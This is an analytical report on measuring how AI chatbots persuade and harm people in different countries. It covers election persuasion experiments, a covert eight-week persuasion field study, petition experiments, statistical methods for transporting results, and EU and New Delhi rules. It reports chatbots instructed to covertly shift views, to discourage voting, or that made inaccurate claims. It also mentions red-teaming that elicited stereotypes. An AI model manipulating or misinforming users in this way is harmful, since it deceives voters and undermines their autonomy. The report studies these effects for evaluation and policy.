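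### Which findings carried over

Although the size of the effect did not transfer, the chatbots seem to have persuaded people in both Canada and Poland largely by offering facts and evidence. When Lin and colleagues told the chatbots not to use either, the gap fell from 10.0 points to about 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to about 2.2 in Poland. In all three countries, chatbots that supported the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims than those that supported the left-leaning one. An evaluator in a fourth country would have good reason to check for both patterns, but could not use these results to predict the size of the effect there.

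A much larger study in Britain shows how much the effect can vary within one country. Kobi Hackenburg and other researchers published it in *Science* in December 2025, and *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) summarises it. The study collected nearly 77,000 responses and tested 19 models on 707 political issues. Persuasiveness rose by about 1.6 percentage points for every tenfold increase in a model's computing power, and training models specifically to persuade made them up to 50% more effective. The most persuasive set-up moved people by an estimated 16 points on average, and by 26 points if they initially disagreed.

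The same changes made the chatbots less accurate. This may matter more for a risk assessment than the 16 points, because a campaign could persuade more people by using a chatbot that misinforms them more. However, Lin and colleagues found no link between a chatbot's accuracy and its persuasiveness, so false claims did not necessarily make the British chatbots more persuasive.

None of these experiments took place in Africa, Asia or Latin America, so evaluators in those regions should look for local experiments before using these numbers. Canada and Poland differ from the United States in their party systems and languages, but all three countries have competitive elections and independent news outlets. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how a chatbot would affect people who otherwise get their news mainly from a state broadcaster. The 3G results suggest that such people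 might be easier to persuade.

### Persuasion in everyday use

In the experiments above, researchers paid people to have a conversation about politics that they might never have in everyday life. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) measured how much difference this makes. The field experiment included only US participants, who were registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota.

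The researchers built a chatbot with web search, voice and other common features. After participants had used it for four weeks to get to know it, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

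Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On whether to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion moved opinions by about 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, and the open conversation moved them by about 21 points.

This tenfold difference arose partly because 40% of the covert chatbot's users never saw it mention basic income. The chatbot brought up the topic in only about 3.4% of conversations, even though the researchers tried to create more openings, for example by adding an economics story to the daily news page.

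Velez and colleagues adjusted for this by dividing the overall effect by the increase in the share of people who encountered an argument, which was 51 percentage points. This gives an effect of 0.068 standard deviations for people who encountered an argument because of the covert chatbot. Lack of exposure therefore accounts for a factor of about two. The remaining factor of about five is probably because a passing mention persuades less than a sustained argument. The sentences about basic income totaled a median of 54 words in the covert conversations, compared with 212 in the open one.

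Repeating the passing mentions did not seem to make them more persuasive. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings saw more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further.

Within one group of Americans, the setting changed the effect by a factor of ten, while the effect differed by a factor of about 2.6 between the United States and the other two countries. The factor of ten reflects both everyday use and a difference in how forcefully the chatbot argued. An evaluator in a target country may still learn more by finding out how often people there discuss politics with chatbots than by repeating the standard experiment.

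Suppose an open conversation with a chatbot shifts people's views by 5 points in each of two countries. If 2% of adults have such a conversation in the first country and 20% do in the second, the average shift across all adults is 0.1 points in the first and 1 point in the second. The effect on the public would be ten times larger in the second country, even though each conversation has the same effect in both.

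Researchers need local data on how often people discuss politics with chatbots, because American figures may not hold in other countries. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, and politics or social issues more broadly in about 5.75%. People with few independent news sources might ask chatbots about politics more often, or they might avoid the subject if they suspect the government is watching.

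Competition also limits covert persuasion. Users of the covert chatbot were somewhat more likely to think it was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it or recommend it. In the United States, they could switch to another chatbot. Competition would be a weaker limit in a country where the government permits only one or two chatbots.

The experiment could underestimate what a determined company or government might achieve, because the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, kept them mild to avoid suspicion, and didn't train the model to persuade. But they also chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views, and expected smaller effects in a prominent election. An experiment on one issue in one country can't show which of these factors would matter more elsewhere.

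### From opinions to actions

Many societal harms depend on what people do, such as staying at home on election day or joining a mob. A chatbot that changes opinions may not change behaviour to the same extent. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured both in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Chatbots tried to persuade them to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address.

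Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. However, a chatbot's effect on opinions was a poor predictor of its effect on signing. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second.

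With so few combinations, these correlations are imprecise. The true values could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5 in the first experiment and −0.6 to 0.8 in the second. The experiments therefore give no support for using opinions to predict actions, or the reverse, but they don't prove that the two are unrelated.

Of the eight strategies, supplying information about the issue was among the best for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing rose mainly among people who already did. A test that measures only opinions could therefore miss a chatbot that spurs existing supporters to act, and those supporters may matter most when the risk is violence against a minority.

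Lin and colleagues also asked people how likely they were to vote. The chatbots' effect on this was less consistent across countries than their effect on candidate preference. In the United States, supporters of both candidates became about 2 points more likely to say they would vote after talking to their own side's chatbot instead of the opposing one. In Canada, neither side showed a clear increase, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the American one. In Poland, Trzaskowski's supporters showed a clear increase of 4.4 points, but Nawrocki's did not. The American comparison also included chatbots that actively discouraged voting.

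The risk of taking an action also varies between countries. Signing a petition takes a British participant a minute and brings some unwanted email. In a country where the police monitor petitions, someone could lose their job for signing, so a British result would probably overstate what a chatbot could get people to do there. A harmful act that the local authorities tolerate could be easier to encourage than in Britain.

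### What surveys can and cannot show

Surveys can cover many more countries than experiments because they don't need a chatbot or random assignment. They can also provide evidence about exposure that the standard experiment leaves out, including how many people use chatbots, who uses them and what for.

In Lin and colleagues' American experiment, opinions tended to change more in conversations where the chatbot responded to the person's own concerns, which seemed a reason to worry about personalised persuasion. In Poland, the researchers randomly assigned some participants to a chatbot that did not personalise its arguments. Its effect on opinions was only 1.6 points smaller, a difference that could be due to chance. Personalisation may matter more in the United States, or the American correlation may have another cause. For example, open-minded people may write more about themselves and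 so get more personal replies.

The same difficulty affects Gallup's November 2026 study of young people and AI companions, chatbots that people treat as friends. A survey in 16 countries can compare how common it is to use them. But if companion users report more loneliness than other young people, the survey can't show whether the companions made them lonelier or loneliness led them to use companions, just as the surveys of teenagers and social media couldn't show cause. Interviewing the same people again a year later would help show which came first. An experiment that randomly assigned some of them to use a companion less would provide stronger evidence.

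### A protocol for several countries

A multi-country experiment should use the same main outcome everywhere. A 0–100 rating is sensitive to small changes, but a concrete choice, such as how someone would vote tomorrow, is easier to compare across countries. To measure societal harm more directly, researchers should also ask whether participants believe specific false claims. Where it is legal and safe, they can also record whether participants take a small real action, such as signing a petition.

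Researchers should use local issues, chosen in the same way in each country. A short pilot survey can identify one issue on which most people have firm views and one on which few do. If chatbots' effects differ between countries only on the issue where most people have firm views, then differences in how firmly people hold those views would be a better explanation than nationality.

Each country needs one group for each side of the issue, talking to a chatbot that argues for that side, and another group that discusses something neutral. Without the neutral group, researchers can measure the gap between the opposing chatbots' effects but can't reliably tell how much each chatbot changed people's views. A fourth group could ask an ordinary chatbot, not instructed to persuade, about the issue. This would test for accidental influence, including from the pro-government slant that Waight and colleagues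 found in chatbots' answers in some national languages.

Researchers should use the same version of the same model in every country, with the same settings and number of messages, during the same weeks. Elections rarely coincide, so an experiment run on the same dates will reach some countries just before a vote and others long after one. Choosing issues that are not on any ballot avoids this problem. If the study is about candidates, researchers should instead run the experiment the same number of days before each election, using a fixed copy of the model so that every country gets the same version.

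The same model may argue well in one language and badly in another. Local speakers who don't know the study's results should read a sample of conversations and judge whether the arguments make sense and the facts are right. If people in one country change their views less because the chatbot wrote clumsy Swahili, the finding reflects how well the model writes the language, and would no longer hold once the model improved.

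Even with a good translation, researchers need to check that people in each country understand the questions and use the scales in the same way. A second translator should translate the questions back into the original language to reveal changes in meaning, and 15 or 20 people in each country should explain in their own words what they think the questions mean. Researchers can also describe an imaginary voter who slightly prefers one candidate and ask participants to place that voter on the scale. If people in one country put the voter at 55 and people in another at 70, a 10-point shift doesn't mean the same thing in both countries.

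Random assignment removes some of these problems. If people in one country tend to give high ratings, they do so in every group, so the tendency cancels out when researchers compare the groups. But if people avoid the ends of the scale, all differences shrink, and a chatbot will seem less persuasive in that country than it is. Where many people are bilingual, researchers can randomly assign the language of each person's questionnaire to see how much the wording matters.

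Comparing countries takes larger samples than finding an effect in one. Lin and colleagues' estimate for Canada, based on 766 participants, had a margin of error of about 2.5 points. With samples of that size, the estimated effects in two countries would have to differ by about 3.6 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. A study would need about 2,200 people per country, not counting the neutral group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points. Testing which national conditions change the effect also requires many countries, as in the planned 23-country social media experiment. Predicting the effect in a new country requires a prediction interval.

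Alongside the experiment, researchers should measure how often politics comes up in people's ordinary chatbot conversations. They could ask a separate sample in each country to share their chat histories, with names removed. These participants should not be sent persuasive messages or paid to discuss politics, since either would change their behaviour.

Researchers must debrief participants afterwards. Nature Asia (2025), summarising Lin and colleagues' study, reports that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. But according to the study's supplement, the researchers told American participants beforehand that the AI was neutral, and revealed only in the debriefing that it had instructions to change their preference. Researchers should tell participants the same thing beforehand in every country, because people who expect persuasion may resist it.

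In their debriefing, Lin and colleagues also explained the limits of AI, warned people not to treat the messages as impartial advice and pointed them to official election websites and fact-checkers. Researchers who measure misinformation should also correct each false claim a participant saw, in the language of the conversation. If there is an election, the debriefing has to come before the vote, even if that rules out a later follow-up. Where political opinions can get people into trouble, researchers should also delete names and contact details right after the debriefing, and should not run the experiment at all if they can't keep the conversations from the authorities.

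## Choosing countries and predicting harm where nobody has tested

Even the planned social media experiment in 23 countries will leave out most of the world, and experiments on chatbot persuasion have covered only a handful of countries. Officials in other countries who want to know how strongly a chatbot would affect people there have to predict it from foreign results. The quality of that prediction depends on what researchers know about the officials' country and which countries they tested.

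### Reweighting a result for another population

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when such a prediction is justified. They call an effect transportable if researchers can calculate it for a new population from an experiment elsewhere, together with data that they can collect in the new population without experimenting. In their simplest example, a trial in Los Angeles measures a treatment's effect in each age group, and researchers want to know its effect in New York, where people are older. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, researchers can weight each age group's effect by that group's share of New York's population:

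*predicted effect = Σ e(z) × p(z)*

Here *e(z)* is the effect in group *z* in the source population, *p(z)* is that group's share of the target population, and Σ means the sum over all groups.

Suppose a persuasion experiment finds that a chatbot shifts the opinions of people who have an independent news source by 1 point and those of people who don't by 5 points. In the source country, 80% of people have such a source, so the average effect is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5, or 1.8 points. In the target country only 30% do, so the predicted average is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 5, or 3.8 points. An official who used the source country's average instead would expect less than half that effect.

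The calculation needs a survey of news habits in the target country and separate results for each group in the source country. If a study publishes only its overall average, nobody else can reweight it.

It also depends on people in the same group responding alike in both countries. Pearl and Bareinboim show such assumptions in a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a square pointing to every variable that might work differently in the two populations. In the news example, a square would point to "has an independent news source", because the shares differ, but none would point to "change in opinion". If every variable had a square, no results from one country would carry over to the other.

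Pearl and Bareinboim remark that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", because explicit assumptions invite criticism. That is a good reason for an official to ask for the diagram. People who know the target country can then look at each variable without a square and say whether they believe it works the same way in both countries.

### How the prediction can fail

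The effect within a group may differ between the countries. If people without independent news in the target country move by 8 points instead of 5, the true average is 5.9. If they move by 2 because they have learned to distrust anything that resembles official information, the true average is 1.7.

Reweighting can make a prediction worse. Pearl and Bareinboim show this with an example that adjusts for language skill instead of age. Language skill is correlated with age but doesn't affect how people respond to the treatment. If New Yorkers are no older than people in Los Angeles but learn the language younger, the treatment has the same effect in both cities, and adjusting for language skill introduces an error.

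The same could happen with news sources. Perhaps an interest in politics makes people hard to persuade, and people without independent news in the source country are mostly those who don't care about politics. In the target country, people are just as interested in politics, but the government has closed most of the newspapers. The true effect there would still be 1.8 points, and the reweighted prediction of 3.8 would be more than twice as high. Researchers couldn't detect this mistake from survey data on news sources alone, because they would also need to know why people lack independent news.

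A chatbot may also change the groups themselves, for instance if people stop reading a newspaper once they can ask it for the news. Group shares measured before the release would then be the wrong weights. Pearl and Bareinboim show that this case needs a different formula, with weights from people who already received the treatment (here, the chatbot), and further assumptions about why the populations differ.

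The prediction also fails if the target country has a kind of person or a channel that the source country lacks. Suppose a quarter of people in the target country get chatbot answers only as forwarded voice messages, and nobody in the source country does. The formula has no value of *e(z)* for them. If the other three quarters move by 3.8 points on average, the national effect is 2.9 points if the voice messages have no effect and 5.4 if they move people by 10 points. Only new evidence about voice messages can narrow that range. The same problem arises if the source experiment took place entirely in regions with a free press, because it provides no information about people who live without one.

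Finally, the outcome may mean something else in the target country. Suppose the experiment measured distrust of the election commission. A rise of 3.8 points damages the institution if the commission is honest, but if it rigged the last two elections, people may have learned something true. The prediction of 3.8 points could then be exactly right without being evidence of societal harm.

### Reweighting in practice

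Measured traits usually explain only part of the difference between places. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) used 680 studies from two projects in which laboratories at 65 sites had repeated the same social-science experiments. For each pair of sites, they used one site to predict the result at the other. Even after they adjusted for traits such as age, gender, education, income and political ideology, the actual results fell outside the predicted ranges too often. They also cite an analysis of welfare-to-work experiments in which differences between participants explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

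These laboratories had tried to run identical experiments. Persuasion experiments in two countries with different languages, parties and news would probably leave more unexplained.

The difference in measured traits between two sites' participants could still serve as a rough upper limit on the unexplained difference between the sites. When Jin and colleagues put both on a standardised scale, the unexplained difference was often smaller than the measured one. Ranges based on this limit reliably contained the actual results and were much narrower than worst-case ranges. Jin and colleagues caution that the method works where sites differ in many small and haphazard ways. I would not rely on it to compare a country with a free press to one with a censored press, because that difference is large and systematic.

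### The countries that get tested are not typical

Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, checked how well early results predict later ones. The American company Opower mailed households letters comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. By February 2013, 58 electricity companies had tried the letters in 111 randomised trials involving 8.6 million households. Allcott used detailed data from the first ten trials to predict the average energy saving in the next 101.

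The predictions were too high by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points, even though the conditions for making them were favourable. The letters were much the same everywhere, the ten trials covered about 508,000 households around the country, and Allcott could adjust for household traits such as income, type of home and energy use. The error is large compared with the saving of around 2% given in press reports based on early results.

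Electricity companies in environmentally minded areas had been more likely to sign up, and their customers responded more to the letters. Many companies had also started with their heaviest users, who had the most to save. These choices made sense for the companies but made the early trials a poor guide to the later ones. An even earlier academic study, in a wealthy California suburb, had found effects three to six times larger than those in the first ten trials.

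The assumption that failed, which Allcott calls "external unconfoundedness", is that whether a site took part is unrelated to the size of the effect there, once researchers have adjusted for measured traits. To predict from one country to another, researchers have to assume that similar people respond equally in both. With many countries they can assume less, because effects can differ as long as the differences average out, as they would if researchers picked countries at random. If the same kinds of country keep volunteering, testing more of them doesn't remove the bias. Allcott concludes that an unbiased prediction for the whole United States might be impossible even after 111 trials.

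Chatbot experiments have a similar problem, since they need researchers with local contacts and a government that allows participants to discuss politics with a chatbot. Countries that censor the news seldom have either. If chatbots persuade people more where the state controls the news, as the 3G results suggest they might, then the average effect in countries that allow these experiments will underestimate the effect in countries that don't.

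Foreign experiments can still be better evidence than local non-experimental studies. In the Opower data, results from randomised trials elsewhere were more informative about a site than non-experimental estimates from the site itself. A local survey showing that chatbot users hold different opinions is therefore not necessarily better evidence than a good foreign experiment.

The usual remedy for site selection bias is to choose sites at random. *Using Survey Data to Obtain More Representative Site Samples for Impact Studies* (2022) describes how American education trials have favoured districts that are larger, more urban and more disadvantaged than average. It also discusses stratified random sampling, in which researchers group sites by important traits and then draw at random within each group.

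William & Mary's *Case Selection Module*, a teaching guide, warns that a small random sample may be atypical. For example, if half the countries in a large pool censor the press, a random draw of four has about a one in eight chance of including only countries that censor it or only countries that don't. Sorting the countries by censorship first, then drawing from each group, avoids this.

### A range for the next country

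The three election experiments by Lin and colleagues show how poorly results from a few countries can predict the result in another. People who talked to opposing chatbots differed by 2.9 points in the United States, 10.0 in Canada and 9.9 in Poland. The mean difference is 7.6 points, with a standard deviation of 4.1 between countries.

A prediction interval is the range in which the result for one new country should fall. For *n* countries, the usual formula is:

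*interval = mean ± t × SD × √(1 + 1/n)*

SD is the standard deviation, and *t* is a multiplier from statistical tables. It is large when *n* is small because a few countries give a poor estimate of the spread. For a 95% interval from three countries, *t* is 4.30. The margin is 4.30 × 4.1 × 1.15, or about 20 points, and the interval runs from about −13 to 28.

A result of −13 would mean that the chatbots had pushed voters strongly towards the candidates they argued against, which is hard to believe, so an official with some knowledge of persuasion can rule out part of the interval. But the official can't tell from the three results alone whether the effect in a fourth country will be negligible or twice as large as in Poland.

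The calculation does not account for sampling error within each country, but removing that error's contribution would reduce the standard deviation only from 4.1 to about 3.9. Using the fairer American figure, 3.8 points for conversations about policy, would still leave a margin of about 18.

More countries help a great deal at first and then hardly at all. If the spread stayed the same, the margins would be:

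| Countries tested | Margin for the average of all countries | Margin for one new country |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±10 | ±20 |
| 10 | ±2.9 | ±9.7 |
| 20 | ±1.9 | ±8.8 |
| No limit | 0 | ±8.1 |

If researchers tested in 20 countries, they would know the worldwide average to within 2 points, but their estimate for a particular country could still be off by almost 9 points. Press accounts usually give the margin for the average, but an official responsible for one country needs the margin for that country.

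To make more precise predictions, researchers need to explain why effects differ between countries. Suppose a single effect modifier, such as how firmly voters have made up their minds, accounted for three quarters of the variance between countries. The remaining standard deviation would halve, and the margin of error on a prediction for a fairly typical country, based on 20 tested countries, would fall from 8.8 points to about 4.4. Without the modifier, testing more countries could not bring the margin below 8.1 points.

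Three countries are too few to identify what makes the effect larger or smaller. The American experiment differed from the other two in several ways besides how firm voters' opinions were, and any of these differences would fit the three results equally well. Slough and Tyson (2024), in *External Validity and Evidence Accumulation*, argue that combining evidence from several contexts requires a fuller understanding of the research than interpreting a single study does. In this case, the American chatbots had different instructions, so 2.9 and 10.0 may not measure the same thing.

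The formula also assumes that the tested countries are a random sample from a group that includes the new one. Even a 20-point margin may be too narrow for a country without the competitive elections and independent news that these three share.

Some decisions require only the direction of an effect, which Egami and Hartman distinguish from its size. If the effects in the tested countries all have the same direction, and the target country's effect lies between the smallest and largest of them, then it has that direction too. It is much easier to believe that the target's effect falls within this range than that it has any particular size, provided that researchers deliberately included countries where they expected weak effects and countries where they expected strong ones. The number of countries with matching results is less convincing evidence. Even if the three tested countries had been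 a random sample, their matching results would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with up to 63% of all countries having an effect in the other direction. With 20 matching results, the limit would be 14%.

### A procedure for choosing countries

The first step is to list the countries where someone will have to make a decision, including those where testing would be difficult. The team then scores each country on conditions that probably change the harm. In this invented example, 2 is the most favourable score and 0 the least:

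| Country | Press freedom | News through open outlets, not private messages | Chatbot's language coverage | Moderation capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The team should not rank the countries by their total scores. C and F have similar totals, 4 and 5, but differ on three of the four conditions.

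Suppose the budget covers three countries at first, and the team has colleagues in A, B and C. To judge whether to test those three, the team can measure the distance between any two countries by adding up the differences between their scores. A and B are 1 apart, and A and E are 8 apart. If the team tests A, B and C, then D is 3 from the nearest tested country, E is 4 and F is 2, for a total of 9. If it tests B, C and D instead, the total is only 4.

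Montiel Olea, Prallon and colleagues (2024), in *Externally Valid Selection of Experimental Sites via the k-Median Problem*, give this method a mathematical justification. For each pair of sites, researchers state the largest difference in effects they consider possible and treat it as the distance between the two. They then choose the test sites that minimise the sum of the distances from each target to its nearest tested site. When effects may vary widely, this choice has the smallest worst-case loss from bad decisions of any deliberate choice of the same number of sites. With 41 sites and up to ten tests, finding the best choice took seconds on a laptop.

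Under the same conditions, the best prediction for each target uses only its nearest tested site. Averaging in more distant sites would reduce random error but add a larger error, because those sites are unlike the target. A Czech official who thinks Czech elections resemble Polish ones much more than American ones would therefore start from Poland's 9.9 points, not the three-country mean of 7.6.

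The team also wants to learn which conditions matter, so the countries with the smallest total distance aren't always the best choice. Testing B, E and F gives a total of 5, slightly worse than the minimum of 4. But B and F differ only in their press freedom scores, so the team would learn more about press freedom by comparing them than from any comparison among B, C and D. A single pair can't settle whether press freedom matters, because two countries always differ in ways that nobody scored. I would still choose B, E and F, since the extra distance is small and knowing an effect modifier would improve the predictions for every country.

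The weights are a judgement too. If press freedom counts double, the total is 6 for B, E and F and 7 for B, C and D, so the order reverses. The team should try several sets of weights and prefer countries that do well under most of them. *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) proposes a related safeguard, in which researchers name in advance the difference that most threatens their conclusion and choose sites that protect against the worst case in that direction. For societal harm, the obvious difference to name is that the target country has a less free press than any tested one.

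The team should then keep one country aside to check its predictions. C is a more demanding test than D, because D is almost the same as E, while C is 3 away from its nearest tested neighbour. Before collecting any data in C, the team should publish its prediction and interval, along with the simple average of the results from B, E and F. A result inside the interval proves little if the interval is wide, so the prediction should also be closer to the actual result than the simple average is. If it isn't, the team has no evidence yet that its effect modifiers help.

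The election experiments show why such a check is worth the money. If researchers had tested only Canada and Poland, the prediction interval for the United States would have been 8.8 to 11.2 points, again ignoring sampling error. The American result was 2.9 points. The interval would have missed it because Canada and Poland happened to have similar results, which made the spread between countries look far smaller than it was.

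### Country ratings and differences within countries

Scores for press freedom usually come from ratings such as those of Freedom House and V-Dem, which reduce many conditions to a few numbers. A country that censors only its newspapers can get the same overall score as one that censors only the internet. In the 3G study, internet censorship and press censorship changed 3G's effect on government approval in opposite directions, so a combined score could hide the difference that matters. The team should use separate scores for each component where they are available.

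Ratings also contain errors, which make effect modifiers look weaker than they are. If 40% of the variation in a rating were random noise, a comparison across countries would show only about 60% of the true relationship between press freedom and the effect, and a team could wrongly conclude that press freedom hardly matters. The conditions that matter most are better measured directly, for example by asking participants where they get their news or by checking how many of a sample of harmful posts a platform removes.

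A rating also describes a past year. Munger (2019), in *Knowledge Decays*, uses "temporal validity" to mean whether a finding still holds at a later time, and argues that the internet changes fast enough to make outdated findings a potentially large source of error. A prediction for a country should therefore have an expiry date. A new media law, a blocked messaging app or a new version of the chatbot would be a reason to redo it sooner.

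National averages can hide large differences too. In the reweighting example, 30% of people in the target country had an independent news source. If that share is 60% in the capital and 5% in a border province, the predicted effects are 2.6 and 4.8 points. An official concerned about violence in the border province would learn little from the national figure of 3.8. Similarly, the average effect of leaving Facebook in Bosnia seemed to come from the less diverse towns.

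Two regions in the same country can count as separate test sites if they have different languages or news sources. Comparing them holds national law and the electoral system constant. This is often cheaper than adding another country, but it can't show the effect of anything that is the same nationwide, such as a ban on foreign news sites.

### Whether to start with the highest-risk countries

There is a strong case for testing first where the danger seems greatest. People there have the most to lose from a delay, and site selection bias makes results from other countries least reliable there. In the invented example, that would mean starting with E.

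However, the place with the largest expected effect can be a poor basis for predicting effects elsewhere. In *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity*, Gechter, Hirano and colleagues (2024) planned trials of a programme that helps migrant workers in South Asia send money home by phone. They had hundreds of possible sites, each a pair of districts that migrants move between. They used an earlier trial in Bangladesh to estimate how informative each site would be about the others.

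The best sites to test were fairly typical. If the researchers instead tested where they expected the largest effects and assumed the results held everywhere, the new experiments could do more harm than good. Testing a single site chosen at random was almost worthless, and each additional well-chosen site added less than the one before. Testing mainly benefited places where it was unclear beforehand whether the programme was worthwhile.

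Gechter and colleagues studied a programme meant to help people, while a harm evaluation is meant to prevent damage, and missing a danger may be much worse than exaggerating one. That strengthens the case for testing in E. But their point about uncertainty still applies. If officials are already nearly sure that a chatbot is too risky for E, a test there is unlikely to change their minds. They can withhold approval now and spend the money on testing in F, where the result could change the decision.

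The team should test in E sooner if people there already use the chatbot and nobody can realistically withdraw it. A test there can show which safeguard to repair first, and waiting for better predictions from other countries would leave people exposed. The team should keep E's result out of its estimates for other countries, except close neighbours such as D.

Of the factors in *H = a × u × s × m × e*, only *e* requires an experiment on people in the high-risk country. Speakers of the local languages can measure *a* by testing the chatbot's answers without recruiting participants, and they can do this from abroad if working inside the country would put them in danger. If the chatbot already gives far more harmful answers there than the rule allows, officials can act before anyone has measured how persuasive the answers are.

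## What laws and commitments require, and how to monitor after release

European law comes closest to requiring companies to check their products in a given country, which would help officials who can't run their own tests. But it covers only the largest services and only risks inside the European Union.

### The duty to consider regions and languages

Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires very large platforms and search engines to assess the systemic risks of their services, including damage to elections and civic debate. They must do this at least once a year and before introducing any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The article, which Prighter reproduces in *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, also requires each assessment to "take into account specific regional or linguistic aspects", including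 those of a single member state.

A platform therefore can't treat the EU as one market. But the sentence doesn't set a minimum number of languages, a test to use or a limit on the gap between languages. The duty also covers only risks "in the Union", so a company could comply fully without checking how its service behaves in Kenya.

Even within the EU, the duty may matter most to small countries. In *Digital Services Act*, the law firm Arthur Cox notes that existing safeguards work better in larger countries. It advises platforms to consider whether safeguards need strengthening for certain languages, particularly in Central and Eastern Europe during the war in Ukraine.

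The duty will soon apply to a chatbot, ChatGPT, which the European Commission designated a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. The threshold for designation is 45 million monthly users in the EU. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) gives the end of December as the deadline for compliance, while Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) puts it in January 2027.

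The public may wait much longer to read the result. According to the DSA Observatory's *The wait is (almost) over! First risk assessment and audit reports*, the Commission designated the first group of services in April 2023, and their duties began four months later. Their first assessments became public in November 2024, 19 months after designation. On the same timetable, OpenAI's first assessment of ChatGPT would become public in spring 2028.

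### What platforms have published

*From First to Second Iteration* (2026), by Liberties and EPD, two European groups that work on civil liberties and democracy, reviews the assessments that Meta, Google, LinkedIn, TikTok and X published in November 2025. It grades them on four benchmarks, from "very weak" to "very strong". Meta's nearly identical reports on Facebook and Instagram got "very weak" for whether outsiders could check that the safeguards worked, and "weak" on the other three. Google did slightly better, partly because it described its internal teams, though it didn't give their size.

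The grades are the judgement of two advocacy groups, and none of the four benchmarks concerns languages or regions. But the review also found that the platforms published no baseline figures or measurable outcomes, which makes it very hard for outsiders to check the duty on languages. Suppose a platform reports that it labels false election posts in every official EU language. To know whether this works in Latvian, a reader needs the share of false election posts in Latvian that got a label before and after the change, and the same figures for a larger language such as German.

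Regulators have not yet said what would be good enough. The Commission and a board of national regulators publish a yearly overview of the risks, but the first edition stated that it was not guidance on how to comply. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises that overview as largely a descriptive compilation.

### The code of practice for AI models

The EU regulates AI models separately, under the AI Act. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Signatories must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The code defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes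 decisions.

A chatbot that gives Estonian voters the wrong deadline by mistake would probably not fit this definition, even if many votes were lost as a result. The definition also doesn't mention language or country, so it doesn't settle whether a persuasion test on Americans is enough for a model that Poles will use. In the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, the American result would have been a poor predictor of the Polish one.

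Olofsson points out that the AI Act doesn't require high-risk systems to work equally well in all the languages of the people they serve. She also writes that no rules require impact assessments to evaluate differences between languages. That may be right for high-risk AI systems, but Article 34 of the Digital Services Act does require very large platforms to take languages into account.

### Outside Europe and the United States

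South Korea's AI Basic Act covers transparency and safety but, according to Olofsson, does not address whether a system works adequately in a given language. Singapore has put more effort into official testing. It led the joint exercise in ten languages, and its media and technology regulator organised a challenge in which over 350 participants from nine Asian countries tried to make language models produce stereotypes in regional languages. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that they succeeded more than 1,000 times.

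The EU obliges companies to assess regional differences but lets them decide what evidence to collect. Singapore's challenge collected evidence in many countries but doesn't oblige companies to fix anything. Its results also can't be used to estimate the rate *a*, because participants were looking for failures and ordinary users ask different questions. A thousand successes could come from 2,000 attempts or from 100,000, so the count alone doesn't give a rate.

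### The New Delhi commitments

The broadest promise on languages so far is in the voluntary New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which a group of AI companies announced at the India AI Impact Summit on 19 February 2026. The Asia Group's *India's AI Trajectory from Consensus to Capability* (2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Cohere, along with the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket.

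The signatories promised that by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, they would publish anonymised, aggregated findings about how people use AI. They also promised to improve how they evaluate AI systems across languages, cultures and local contexts. To do this, companies and governments are to develop datasets, benchmarks and expertise for under-represented languages. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) reports, however, that signatories keep "flexibility" in their choice of tools and methods.

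The Indian minister who announced the commitments did not specify a number of languages or any penalties, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026). The Asia Group expects companies to report progress through an existing international framework, the Hiroshima AI Process. A company that added one test in one language could plausibly claim progress.

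The promise on usage could help evaluators estimate *u*, the number of uses in each country. But its stated purpose is to inform policy on jobs, skills and productivity, so a company could keep the promise without publishing how often people in Nigeria ask a chatbot about elections.

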